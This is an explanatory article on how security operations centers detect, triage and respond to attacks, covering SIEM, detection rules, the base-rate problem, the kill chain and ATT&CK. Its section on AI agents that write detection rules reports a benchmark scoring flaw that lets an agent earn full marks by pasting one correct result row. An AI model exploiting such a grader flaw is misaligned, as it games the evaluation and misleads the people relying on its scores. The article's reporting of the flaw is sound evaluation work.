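# How Security Operations Divide Defense into Detection, Triage and Response

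## What a security operations center does and how its work is divided

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team, tools and procedures an organization uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Companies, universities and government departments run their own or pay an outside provider. According to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a SOC exists to limit the damage from attacks that get past preventive controls. Debar (2021), in *Security Operations & Incident Management*, traces the idea to a 1981 report by James Anderson, who held that full protection was out of reach. It would require complete control over every part of a system, which would make the system much less useful, and past some point the cost outweighs the gain. Anderson therefore proposed adding detection to protection.

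A SOC protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Outsiders should not be able to read the data, nobody should tamper with the data or systems, and the people who need them should be able to use them. The first strategy in *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, is to know what the SOC is protecting and why, including which systems are critical, which laws apply and how users normally behave. For example, a midnight login to the accounts system is less suspicious at a firm with a night shift.

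### Telemetry, the SIEM and alerts

SOC analysts work mostly from telemetry, the records that computers, networks and accounts produce of their activity, and rarely watch an attack directly. A record might show that an account logged in to a particular machine at 9:14, or that a program opened a connection to a particular address.

Much of the telemetry comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on individual laptops, phones and servers. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), the memorandum that told US federal agencies how to adopt EDR, defines it as continuous real-time monitoring and collection of endpoint data, combined with rules-based automated response and analysis. The response can be as drastic as cutting a computer off from the network.

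These records, and those from mail systems, firewalls and login servers, go to a central store called the SIEM (security information and event management). *To SOC or not to SOC*, a blog post by David S for the NCSC, explains that the SIEM takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts. Getting the logs in is a large part of the work. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its partners abroad, describes some of what this involves. Engineers have to reconcile field names when one product stores an address under "src_ip" and another under "sourceAddress", and they have to make timestamps from different time zones consistent. If a company forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which check passwords on a Windows network, the SIEM has no record of events on the other two.

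An alert is a notice that some activity matched a detection rule or looked abnormal. It does not prove an attack. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)*, a specification for evaluating such products, defines an alert as a notification of "potentially unauthorized activity". An alert on activity that is not an attack is a false positive. Analysts often use a separate term, benign trigger, when the rule matched what its writer intended but the activity was legitimate in that organization, such as an administrator running a tool that intruders also use. A false negative is an attack that raises no alert, so the SOC does not know to count it at the time.

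### From alert to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the official US guidance on incident response. It is revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks security law or policy or imminently threatens to. A SOC spends much of its day deciding whether adverse events are also incidents.

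Nelson and colleagues organize the work under six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which includes setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The previous revision, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of activities that a separate team carried out when something went wrong. Incidents were rarer then, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves lawyers, executives, system owners and outside providers. The current revision no longer describes how to perform each activity, because methods change too fast and differ too much between organizations. It lists outcomes instead, and each organization decides which person or tool will produce them.

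Practitioners usually divide the same work into finer stages. Detection produces the alert. Nelson and colleagues say monitoring should cover networks, computers, buildings, staff activity and service providers, and they expect so much material that software must filter it down to an amount people can read. Enrichment adds context to an alert, such as who owns the machine, what it is for, and whether threat intelligence (knowledge about attackers, their tools and their aims) lists the address it contacted as malicious.

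Triage is the decision to close an alert or investigate it further. Debar gives the operator three options: ignore the alert, follow a procedure, or escalate the alert by passing it to a more skilled analyst. A playbook is a procedure written in advance for one type of alert, and SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software can run some playbooks without a person. Nelson and colleagues instead use "escalation" for adding resources or time to a case and "elevation" for involving higher management, though SOC staff commonly call both escalation. Nelson and colleagues also say that organizations should not handle incidents first come, first served. They describe assessing each incident's risk and ranking incidents by it as "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process.

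Investigation reconstructs what happened, in what order and on which machines. It also establishes how far the intruder got, which Nelson and colleagues count among the hardest parts of the job. If the search is superficial, the intruder may carry on indefinitely on unchecked machines. Response then has two parts. Containment stops the spread, for instance by moving an infected computer to an isolated network, and eradication removes what the intruder left behind, such as malware or a hijacked account. Recovery restores normal operation from clean backups, with new passwords and patched software. Recovery may also require replacing the hardware if the intruder is very skilled and some of their methods remain unknown.

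In 2021, Debar judged that software fully or partly handled monitoring, analysis and planning, but that automated execution of responses was less mature.

### An intrusion at a payroll office

An invented attack helps show how the work is divided. On a Tuesday morning, a payroll clerk receives an email that looks like a question about a payslip and opens the attached document. The document starts a small program, which copies a password saved in the clerk's browser and sends it to the attacker. On Thursday evening, the attacker works remotely through the clerk's computer and uses the password to log in to the file server that holds the payroll records. The attacker copies the records to the clerk's computer and from there to a storage service outside the company.

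*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, ASD's ACSC's companion to the Australian guidance, lists the records that each kind of system should send to the SIEM. The intrusion leaves these traces in those records.

| Step | What the tools record | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk opens the attachment | Mail appliance: sender, recipients, subject, attachment name. EDR: the program that ran | Whether the clerk was expecting the message |
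| The program steals the password | EDR: the program's activity and its network connection | That a working password was in the data it sent |
| The attacker logs in to the file server | Domain controller (a server that checks logins): account, time, success | Who was at the keyboard |
| The payroll data leave | Firewall and routers: destination and amount of traffic | The contents, if the connection is encrypted |

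Each row could have an innocent explanation. Payroll clerks routinely open attachments. This clerk's account is authorized to use the payroll server, and the login comes from the clerk's usual computer. Companies send payroll files to banks and accountants. The attacker may also read the files unnoticed, because the only file-access events on the Australian list of EDR logs are unsuccessful, unauthorized attempts, and the attacker's attempts succeed with valid permissions.

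MITRE considers endpoint data generally more informative than network data for finding and confirming intrusions, and in this case the clerk's computer does hold the most evidence. But relying on endpoint data alone is risky. Reed's *Insights from CISA's red team findings and the evolution of EDR* describes a simulated attack that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran against a critical infrastructure organization. The assessors found that the organization relied heavily on EDR and lacked protection at the network level.

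Logs don't contain all the information the SOC needs. Only the clerk can tell an analyst whether the Thursday evening login was the clerk's own, and only the payroll manager is likely to know whether a large transfer was due that week. ASD's ACSC says security teams need the authority to question users about their behavior on the network in order to investigate a stolen password properly.

### Bounded components

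Several parts of this arrangement do narrow jobs on terms that somebody else has laid down. A part counts as a bounded component if it passes four tests:

1. Its task is fixed. Someone has decided beforehand what it is to produce.
2. Its information is limited to records that someone has chosen to give it.
3. Its authority is limited to a set list of actions.
4. Its stopping point is fixed, so that it finishes when a stated condition holds and does not decide for itself how long to go on.

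A SIEM rule that raises an alert whenever an account logs in to the payroll server after 8 p.m. passes easily. It compares login records with a clock, can only raise the alert, and then stops. An EDR setting that isolates any computer running a known piece of malware can do more, but it also passes. A tool that passes can still do harm. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake ordinary behavior for an attack, isolate the systems involved and disrupt the organization's services.

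People can also be bounded components. A junior analyst comes close when working through a playbook for suspicious emails, with access to the mail logs and permission to close the alert or pass it on. Organizations write down the limits of authority in particular. Nelson and colleagues expect an incident response policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that leadership may keep decisions about critical services for itself.

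An investigator's work is hard to specify in advance. Nelson and colleagues tell investigators to look for signs of the intruder on known target machines and other potential targets, but nobody can say beforehand which records to check or when the search will have gone far enough. MITRE's staffing advice reflects this difficulty. MITRE recommends enough structure to keep the work consistent and prompt, but also freedom to act on intuition and experience.

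*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is a well-known statement of the idea that a very capable system could consist largely of bounded parts. It describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, meaning systems that deliver results by performing tasks, with no need for a single agent pursuing its own goals. Specialized services combine into complex ones, and some only coordinate the others. Drexler's example is translation, a "bounded, episodic" task that ends once one text has been turned into another, even if the system draws on deep knowledge of history or chemistry. For the same reason, the limit on information in the four tests applies to the records of the case and not to a component's general knowledge. Drexler mentions security among the services AI could supply, and the SOC is a hard practical test of the idea because intruders, unlike anything in the translation example,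 try to avoid being noticed. Practitioners already describe SOC work in similar terms. *SOC Service Areas* (Rodman, Kraus and Novak, 2024) sorts it into "service areas" and matches them to an earlier, five-part version of NIST's Functions.

### What the attacker wants

Each step of an attack has an immediate purpose, and the attack as a whole has a broader aim. The immediate purpose is often clear from the step itself. For example, an analyst can conclude from the EDR records alone that someone who steals a password wants to log in with it.

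The aim of the payroll intrusion is much less clear. The attacker may want to sell the employees' personal details, extort money by threatening to publish them, or learn how salaries are paid in order to divert next month's payments. Or the attacker may want one employee's home address and have taken the other files to hide that. All of these would leave the same four rows in the table. To tell them apart, somebody has to look for evidence that would be expected under one aim but not the others, such as a changed bank account number or a similar theft at another company. The right response also depends on the aim, since the company should halt the next payroll run if the attacker plans to divert payments, but warn the employee if the attacker is targeting one person.

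A conclusion of this sort requires a person or a system to weigh the combined evidence from several steps against a hypothesis about the attacker's aim. Finding that two events involve the same account and the same computer is simpler, and software can do it by matching fields.

The official guidance allows for such judgments but gives little detail on how to reach them. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors that include the stage the activity has reached and the characterization of the threat actor. No single alert supplies either one, and calling an attack "early" already assumes where it is going. MITRE goes further and holds that a SOC cannot predict attacks without what it calls adversary association, which means linking malicious activity to a likely adversary or a known pattern of behavior. This does not require certainty about who is responsible.

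The choice of response can depend on this, and there may be little time to decide. Suppose an analyst notices the Thursday login before any data have left. Disabling the clerk's account at once protects the records but alerts the attacker, and the company may never learn what the attacker was after. Nelson and colleagues describe an alternative in which defenders redirect the intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch what the intruder does. They advise talking to the legal department first, and they warn that a delay in shutting the attacker out can be dangerous, because the attacker may use the time to gain more access or break into other systems.

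## How detection rules turn logs into alerts, and why most alerts are benign

A company's SIEM may take in millions of records a day, and detectors pick out the few that an analyst will see. Most detectors work in one of three ways. A signature rule describes a pattern that a known kind of attack leaves in a record. A correlation rule combines several records from a set period. A learned baseline is a statistical model of normal activity, and the detector raises an alert when activity departs from it.

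| Detector | Input | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | One record or network message | An alert that names the matched pattern | A new variant of the attack, or an intruder with a valid password |
| Correlation rule | Several records that share an account, computer or address within a time window | One alert for the group | An attacker who works too slowly for the window, or a step that no sensor records |
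| Learned baseline | Past activity and current activity | A score, or an alert when the score is high | An attacker who behaves like the account's owner |

Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *CTI-REALM*, a benchmark for AI agents that write detection rules, give an example of a simple signature. The Linux command "at" schedules another command to run later, and intruders can use it to keep their access to a machine. In words, the rule is:

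```
Search:    records of programs starting on Linux computers
Match if:  the program is "at"
           and the command line pipes another command into it
Then:      raise an alert
```

The same rule also fires when an administrator schedules a backup this way, and it misses an intruder who uses a different scheduling program. Engineers often write such rules in Sigma, an open format that works across SIEMs, and label them with a code from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques.

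*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025), a study of network rules at a commercial SOC, shows how to turn a noisy signature into a correlation rule. The original rule raised an alert whenever someone requested the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web platform, even if the server did not run ColdFusion. The new version marks the request and raises an alert only if the server then answers with code 200, which suggests that it granted access. This works only where the sensor captures both the request and the response. Some SOCs monitor only their most important servers, so they may have a record of a laptop looking up a malicious website but not of the connection that followed.

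A baseline for the payroll clerk's account might cover its usual hours, computers and amounts of data. The attacker logged in from the clerk's own computer with the clerk's own password, so only the late hour and the large copy could stand out. At the end of the month, when payroll staff work late on large files, both might look normal.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose the company's systems produce 1,000,000 events a day, and 10 of them belong to an attack. A detector raises alerts on 90% of the malicious events (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The analysts then receive 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%.

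Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any set of numbers:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Here that is 0.9 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999), or about 0.009. The second term in the brackets is over a hundred times larger than the first because harmless events are much more common.

Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. In a later journal version, Axelsson (2000) compared the problem to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend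 to find this surprising because they overlook how rare the disease is.

Better recall barely improves precision. If the detector in the example caught all 10 malicious events, its precision would still be just under 1%. To reach 50% precision while catching 9 of the 10, it could raise only 9 false alerts among 999,990 harmless events. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, roughly 1/110 of the original rate.

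The calculation treats every event separately, which makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. All 10 malicious events may come from one intrusion, and the SOC may need to notice only one of them. Several weak alerts about the same computer can also be stronger evidence together than any one alone.

### Alerts at a supercomputing center

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115.6 million network alerts received by the nine-member SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois from April 2018 to July 2022. They worked with two of the SOC's analysts to sort 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onward by cause.

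| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About half of the alerts were certainly benign. Another quarter came from real but unsuccessful attacks, mostly scans of the network for weak points. The unknown alerts could include more of both, as well as attacks that the SOC missed, so these figures do not prove that most alerts were benign.

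The benign triggers had mundane causes. Outside security firms hired to test the center's defenses set off 2.7 million alerts. About 2.6 million more were notices that logging had failed. Another 1.4 million came from a rule that treats an outside domain name on an internal address as a sign of a break-in, because the center hosts websites for partner organizations. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test automatic blocking and had not documented.

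The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks are also less informative than they seem, because 1,101 of them came from a single intrusion. In November 2021, an attacker found a database server with an account that had no password. The attacker logged in at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded three files two minutes later, and neither step raised an alert. The alerts started when the attacker used the server to scan other computers and guess their passwords. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11. Without the scanning and password guessing, the attacker would have been much harder to find.

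Eleven attacks succeeded over the whole four years, and four of them raised no relevant network alert. Those four all involved hijacked user accounts, as in the payroll example. The center's researchers log in from all over the world, so a login from abroad is not suspicious in itself. The SOC learned of two of the attacks from the users and of the other two from other people or tools.

Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts in the later period but still left almost 13,800 a day, so Yang and colleagues tested whether a baseline could help rank them. They scored each computer each day by how rare its combination of alert types was. All three successful attacks from that period scored unusually high, but three are too few to show how many harmless computers an analyst would also have to check.

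The center is also unusual because it deliberately leaves parts of its network open to outsiders. The data come from a network sensor and exclude EDR alerts, so a typical company's mix of alerts could be quite different.

### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs for *99% False Positives* (2022). The title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives but said they still had to look at them. In the survey, one participant said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

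The analyst's 99% is a share of alerts, whereas the false-positive rate in Bayes' theorem is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert. In the worked example, 99% of the alerts are false even though the false-positive rate is only 0.1%.

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed practitioners and found that they used "false positive" for both false alarms and benign triggers. A false alarm occurs when a faulty tool or rule raises an alert without any security-related event. A typical benign trigger comes from a rule that correctly identifies outdated versions of Java, which many companies keep because older systems depend on them. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

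A better rule can eliminate a false alarm, but to recognize a benign trigger, the SOC needs knowledge about the organization that it doesn't have. One team investigated a flood of diagnostic network traffic that even the network staff at the next desks could not explain. The traffic came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC.

One SOC customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off an alert for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a website. The SOC manager thought the rule was poor but could not switch it off because SQL injection is a real threat.

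### How engineers write, tune and retire rules

A finished detection rule has a limited scope, but writing and maintaining it is much more open-ended work. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at nine organizations who create or change network detection rules. Many of these organizations buy sets of tens of thousands of rules, add their own, and disable the ones that cause trouble.

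All 17 said a rule should be specific to its threat. A rule that is too specific, though, misses the next version of the same malware. One incident responder tries to use a single rule to cover perhaps 80% of web shells, the small programs that let an attacker control a web server.

Engineers test rules on real traffic, but that traffic rarely contains the attack they want to detect. One company therefore tries new rules on the networks of several of its biggest customers and treats a lack of alerts as a good sign. This result suggests that the rule will not overwhelm the SOC with alerts, but it is little evidence of whether the rule would detect the attack.

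The interviews show the same bias. Everyone judged rules by the number of alerts, and 16 people mentioned false positives, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Analysts notice noise immediately but may never discover a missed attack. Their time is also limited. One interviewee described a SOC that could process about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number its commercial rules produced. With the detector in the worked example, that SOC would leave about 700 alerts a day unread.

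A single bad rule can overwhelm a SOC. One vendor started flagging all use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol that attackers can exploit but that many companies still used legitimately. When one SOC put the rule into production, "it broke everything", according to an employee. Engineers tolerate more noise when the threat is severe, and the same employee would accept a rule for such a threat even if half its alerts were wrong.

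Deciding when to retire a rule is harder. Of the seven organizations that tailor their coverage to a particular network, five remove rules that no longer apply to it, such as those for software the client has since updated. Teuwen and Zambon's data suggest some caution. The SOC they studied reported 42 incidents in 390 days, and 10 of them set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One rule from 2014, written for the Zeus malware, detected a different infection that generated website names in a similar way. Four other incidents set off only rules that were at most a week old.

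Most rules take up none of analysts' time. The SOC had about 290,000 rules, but only 791 of those meant to prompt an investigation raised any alert. A small number caused most of the noise, so Teuwen and Zambon asked a senior analyst to rewrite some of the noisiest. The analyst made them respond only to successful attacks, for instance, or limited how often they could repeat an alert. Over 27 days, the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts than the old ones.

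The evidence that the new rules still detect attacks is weaker. In a standard set of recorded traffic, they detected the same successful attacks as before, but those recordings cover only a few types of attack. Teuwen and Zambon also assumed that the SOC had missed no incidents, since its dealings with customers had revealed none, but the customers might also have been unaware of missed incidents.

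### How a suppression can hide an attack

Rewriting rules takes time, so SOCs often suppress the noisy ones instead. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, describe filters that turn off a rule for one computer or for all of them. A SOC would want such filters because benign alerts can be so numerous. The educational institution in their study received 24.5 million alerts in about five weeks, and none related to a security incident.

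Suppose the payroll company uses the SIEM rule that flags logins to the payroll server after 8 p.m. The rule triggers alerts at the end of every month, when the clerks work late. These alerts are benign, so an engineer adds an exception for the clerks' accounts. The attacker then logs in at 9 p.m. on Thursday with the stolen password. The SIEM still stores the record but raises no alert, because the exception covers anyone who uses those accounts.

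Attackers can also exploit an exception. Teuwen and Zambon discuss a rule that flags web requests labelled as coming from a standard component of the Go programming language that some malware uses. Tailscale, a legitimate networking program, uses the same component, so they propose ignoring requests that contain a header specific to Tailscale. They warn that an attacker who knows about an exception may be able to evade the rule by imitating whatever the exception depends on. In this case, malware could add the Tailscale header to its requests.

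Merging alerts can also remove evidence. The sensor that Yang and colleagues studied combined many scans from one address into a single alert and left out the list of computers scanned. As a result, only 52% of the alerts identified a target. The researchers recovered many of the missing target addresses from connection logs, which the center deletes after two years.

### AI agents that write detection rules

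Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft published their benchmark in March 2026 to test whether AI agents can do a detection engineer's job. They attacked Linux computers, cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and collected the logs. In each of 50 tasks, an agent receives a description of what to detect. It finds a relevant threat intelligence report, works out which logs contain the evidence, queries them, and submits a Sigma rule and a query that should find the attack.

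The final detection counts for 65% of the score and the earlier steps for the rest. The best of the 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. The models averaged 0.585 on Linux tasks, many of which involve a single step, but only 0.282 on cloud tasks, which require agents to connect evidence from several logs.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, October 2026) re-examined the benchmark with 26 models and found serious flaws in the scoring. Most importantly, the benchmark grades the result rows that the agent pastes into its answer and never runs the submitted query. An agent can therefore get full marks for the query by pasting one correct row, even if the query misses the rest of the attack. Under the original scoring, an agent that uses up its 70 messages also gets zero for the whole task, including the steps it has already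 passed. DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 with a higher limit.

Garg and colleagues then ran the submitted queries on the 36 tasks where every query in the answer key returned events. The median model had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.74. Grok-4.6 did best overall, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.86. The original method had made some models look much worse than they were. GPT-5.6-luna's queries scored 0.35 under that method, across all 50 tasks, and 0.75 when run on the 36. Different models were best at different steps, so Garg and colleagues suggest giving each step to the model that does it best. This would divide rule writing into narrower parts, but they did not test it.

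The precision of 0.64 on the benchmark is not comparable to the 0.9% in the worked example, because the benchmark's logs cover only one to three days and every task is built around an attack that took place in that time. At a company where the attack is absent on most days, the same query would return only harmless events on those days, so its precision over a year could be far lower. The benchmark also ends when the agent submits its rule, so it does not test the tuning that follows in a real SOC.

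## The kill chain and MITRE ATT&amp;CK as ways to divide an attack into steps

Most detection rules catch a single act, such as a program starting or an account logging in. Defenders also need to describe how the acts in an attack fit together, and two models for this are widespread. The kill chain divides an intrusion into seven phases in a fixed order. ATT&CK, the catalogue whose codes engineers attach to Sigma rules, divides an intrusion into much finer steps, with no fixed order.

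### The seven phases of the kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, developed the kill chain at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They wanted to stop well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal military and commercial secrets. The term comes from military doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to striking it. Doctrine calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The phases of an intrusion are:

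1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker packs malware together with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, often inside a PDF or Office file.
3. **Delivery.** The file reaches the target by email, website or USB stick.
4. **Exploitation.** The attacker's code runs, either through a software flaw or because the attacker has tricked a user into starting it.
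5. **Installation.** The code installs a backdoor that lets the attacker come back.
6. **Command and control.** The infected computer contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker can now operate it by hand.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker copies data, damages something or moves on to other computers.

The attacker has to get through every phase, so Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation breaks the chain". For each phase they list tools that could detect, block, slow or mislead the attacker. In the sixth phase, for example, a firewall can block the connection to the attacker's server, and a false answer to an address lookup can redirect it.

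The argument works for a single attempt, but these groups try again and change whatever failed. Hutchins and colleagues therefore want defenses at several phases, so that an attacker who changes one part of the operation is still caught at another phase. The order of the phases also helps with investigation. An analyst who finds a backdoor knows that delivery succeeded and can look for the email that carried it.

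The main example in the kill chain paper is a series of three malicious emails that reached Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first, about an aerospace conference, went to five people and carried a PDF that exploited a known flaw. The second came a day later from the same sender, with a new subject but the same backdoor. The third arrived on March 23 from a new sender, under the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", and exploited a PowerPoint flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about. No patch existed, but the defenders recognized an internet address reused from the second email and the backdoor used in both earlier emails.

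This is one case, chosen by the defenders, in which the attacker reused a lot from one attempt to the next. The defenders also stopped all three attempts before the seventh phase, so they never saw what the attacker would have taken, a drawback the paper does not dwell on. Hutchins and colleagues recommend working out intent by comparing the targets of many intrusions over time and examining any stolen data, which is separate from identifying the phases of one attack.

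### Tactics, techniques and procedures

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to record what intruders do once they are inside a Windows network. It draws mainly on public reports of real attacks, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain its structure in *MITRE ATT&CK*. A tactic is the attacker's goal in taking a step, such as Credential Access, which means getting hold of passwords or similar secrets. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, such as OS Credential Dumping, which means copying the secrets that an operating system keeps. A sub-technique is more specific, such as reading the memory of LSASS, a Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is the way a particular attacker carries out a technique or sub-technique. For example, the group APT28 might use the scripting tool PowerShell to insert code into LSASS.

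ATT&CK also links each technique to the records that could reveal it. Strom and colleagues describe a list of data sources for every technique, which a defender could use to find the techniques that process monitoring would help to detect. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) announced that version 18 replaces this arrangement by giving each technique a detection strategy, a general description of how to detect it. The strategy contains one or more analytics for particular platforms, such as Windows or Linux. Each analytic lists the data components, or types of record, that it requires, as Dunham explains in a blog post about which logs to collect.

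The current version is 20, which MITRE released on October 13, 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives these totals for company networks and cloud services:

| Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Detection strategies | Analytics | Data components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 227 | 479 | 703 | 1,770 | 106 |

The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics.

### The payroll intrusion in both models

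An analyst could map the payroll intrusion like this:

| Step | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic | ATT&CK technique | Data component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk opens the attachment | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution | Phishing, User Execution | Application Log Content, Process Creation |
| The program steals the saved password | No clear phase | Credential Access | Credentials from Password Stores | File Access |
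| The attacker operates the clerk's computer | Installation, command and control | Command and Control | Remote Access Tools | Network Connection Creation |
| The attacker logs in to the file server | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | Remote Services, Valid Accounts | Logon Session Creation |
| The attacker copies the records | Actions on objectives | Collection | Data from Network Shared Drive | Network Share Access |
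| The records leave the company | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service | Network Traffic Flow |

The kill chain puts half the rows into its last phase, and the automatic theft of the password doesn't fit any phase well. ATT&CK separates these steps. If the company reports "Credentials from Password Stores" to another firm, staff there know what to look for even if they use different products. Each row could also become the job of one bounded component.

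The ATT&CK columns don't show the order of events. The rows are in sequence only because someone already knew what happened. The columns also leave out what the attacker could have done but didn't, which is evidence of what the attacker wanted. The attacker controlled a payroll clerk's computer for two days and could have read the clerk's email, encrypted the files or changed an employee's bank details.

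The tactics also leave out the aim of the whole operation, because each one describes the purpose of a single step. Collection followed by Exfiltration could fit theft, espionage or preparation for sabotage. ATT&CK has a tactic for sabotage, called Impact, but the SOC can record it only once the damage has begun.

Techniques are also weak evidence of who is responsible. The payroll attacker stole passwords saved in browsers and took files from a sensitive file server. MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* page lists both techniques for a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American critical infrastructure. Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an attack from its techniques alone, since many groups share them. They refer analysts to the Diamond Model, which also covers the attacker's infrastructure and victims.

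### Attacks that skip phases

Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as carrying a payload across a trusted boundary and acting from inside. Critics object that many attacks no longer work this way. For example, an attacker could buy a clerk's password from another criminal and log in to a payroll service in the cloud. This attack needs no malicious file, exploit or backdoor, so phases two to six of the kill chain may never happen. A company that relied on its email filter to break the chain would not have stopped it.

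Hutchins and colleagues presented the kill chain as a model of computer espionage, and their cases involved malicious email attachments. They were less rigid than the diagram suggests, since they counted tricking a user as exploitation and allowed for an attacker who uses one computer only to reach the next. The chain remains useful for attacks of the kind they studied. Staff of a US Senate committee later used it to look for missed opportunities in the 2013 breach at the retailer Target.

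ATT&CK avoids the objection because its tactics have no order, and MITRE notes that a single intrusion may not include all of them. But without an order, an analyst can't infer from one step that particular earlier steps must have happened. MITRE considers the two models complementary, and some detection software uses attack stages to connect alerts. The *Blog Posts* page of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center at MITRE, describes another remedy called Attack Flow, which helps defenders turn the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence. Defenders have to reconstruct the order separately for each incident, and they need to have found evidence of each step.

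### What a coverage chart counts

A coverage chart, or heatmap, shows the ATT&CK techniques in a grid and colors those the SOC has a rule for. Managers use these charts to find gaps and compare products. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked.

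Virkud and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques. Carbon Black had at least one rule for 55% of them, Splunk for 52% and Elastic for 48%. Many of these rules were for activity the vendors considered minor. When only rules with a high or critical risk score were counted, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black doesn't publish risk scores.

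No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and judged that 21 had no effective detection method. Another eight involved activity on other organizations' systems, such as reading about the target on social media. A vendor could still increase its coverage by writing rules for some of these techniques, but the rules might produce little except false positives, which could make detection worse.

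A colored square also doesn't show how many rules cover a technique. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers use trusted Windows programs to run malicious code. Across the products, 10% to 13% of techniques had only one rule. All three products had dedicated rules for nine threats, such as the Ryuk ransomware, but the vendors generally disagreed about which techniques those rules detect. Virkud and colleagues found the competing labels equally valid, so two products could detect the same attack and color different squares.

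The study counted labels and ran no attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks each product would miss. It does show that a coverage percentage is a poor substitute for measuring missed attacks.

Strom and colleagues at MITRE had already made much of this case, writing that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that covering all of it is unrealistic. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about a network, but so do people fixing a connection. Storing a record of each use may be enough, because an alert for each one would overwhelm analysts. Even a perfect record of ipconfig use would not cover the technique, since PowerShell can retrieve the same settings.

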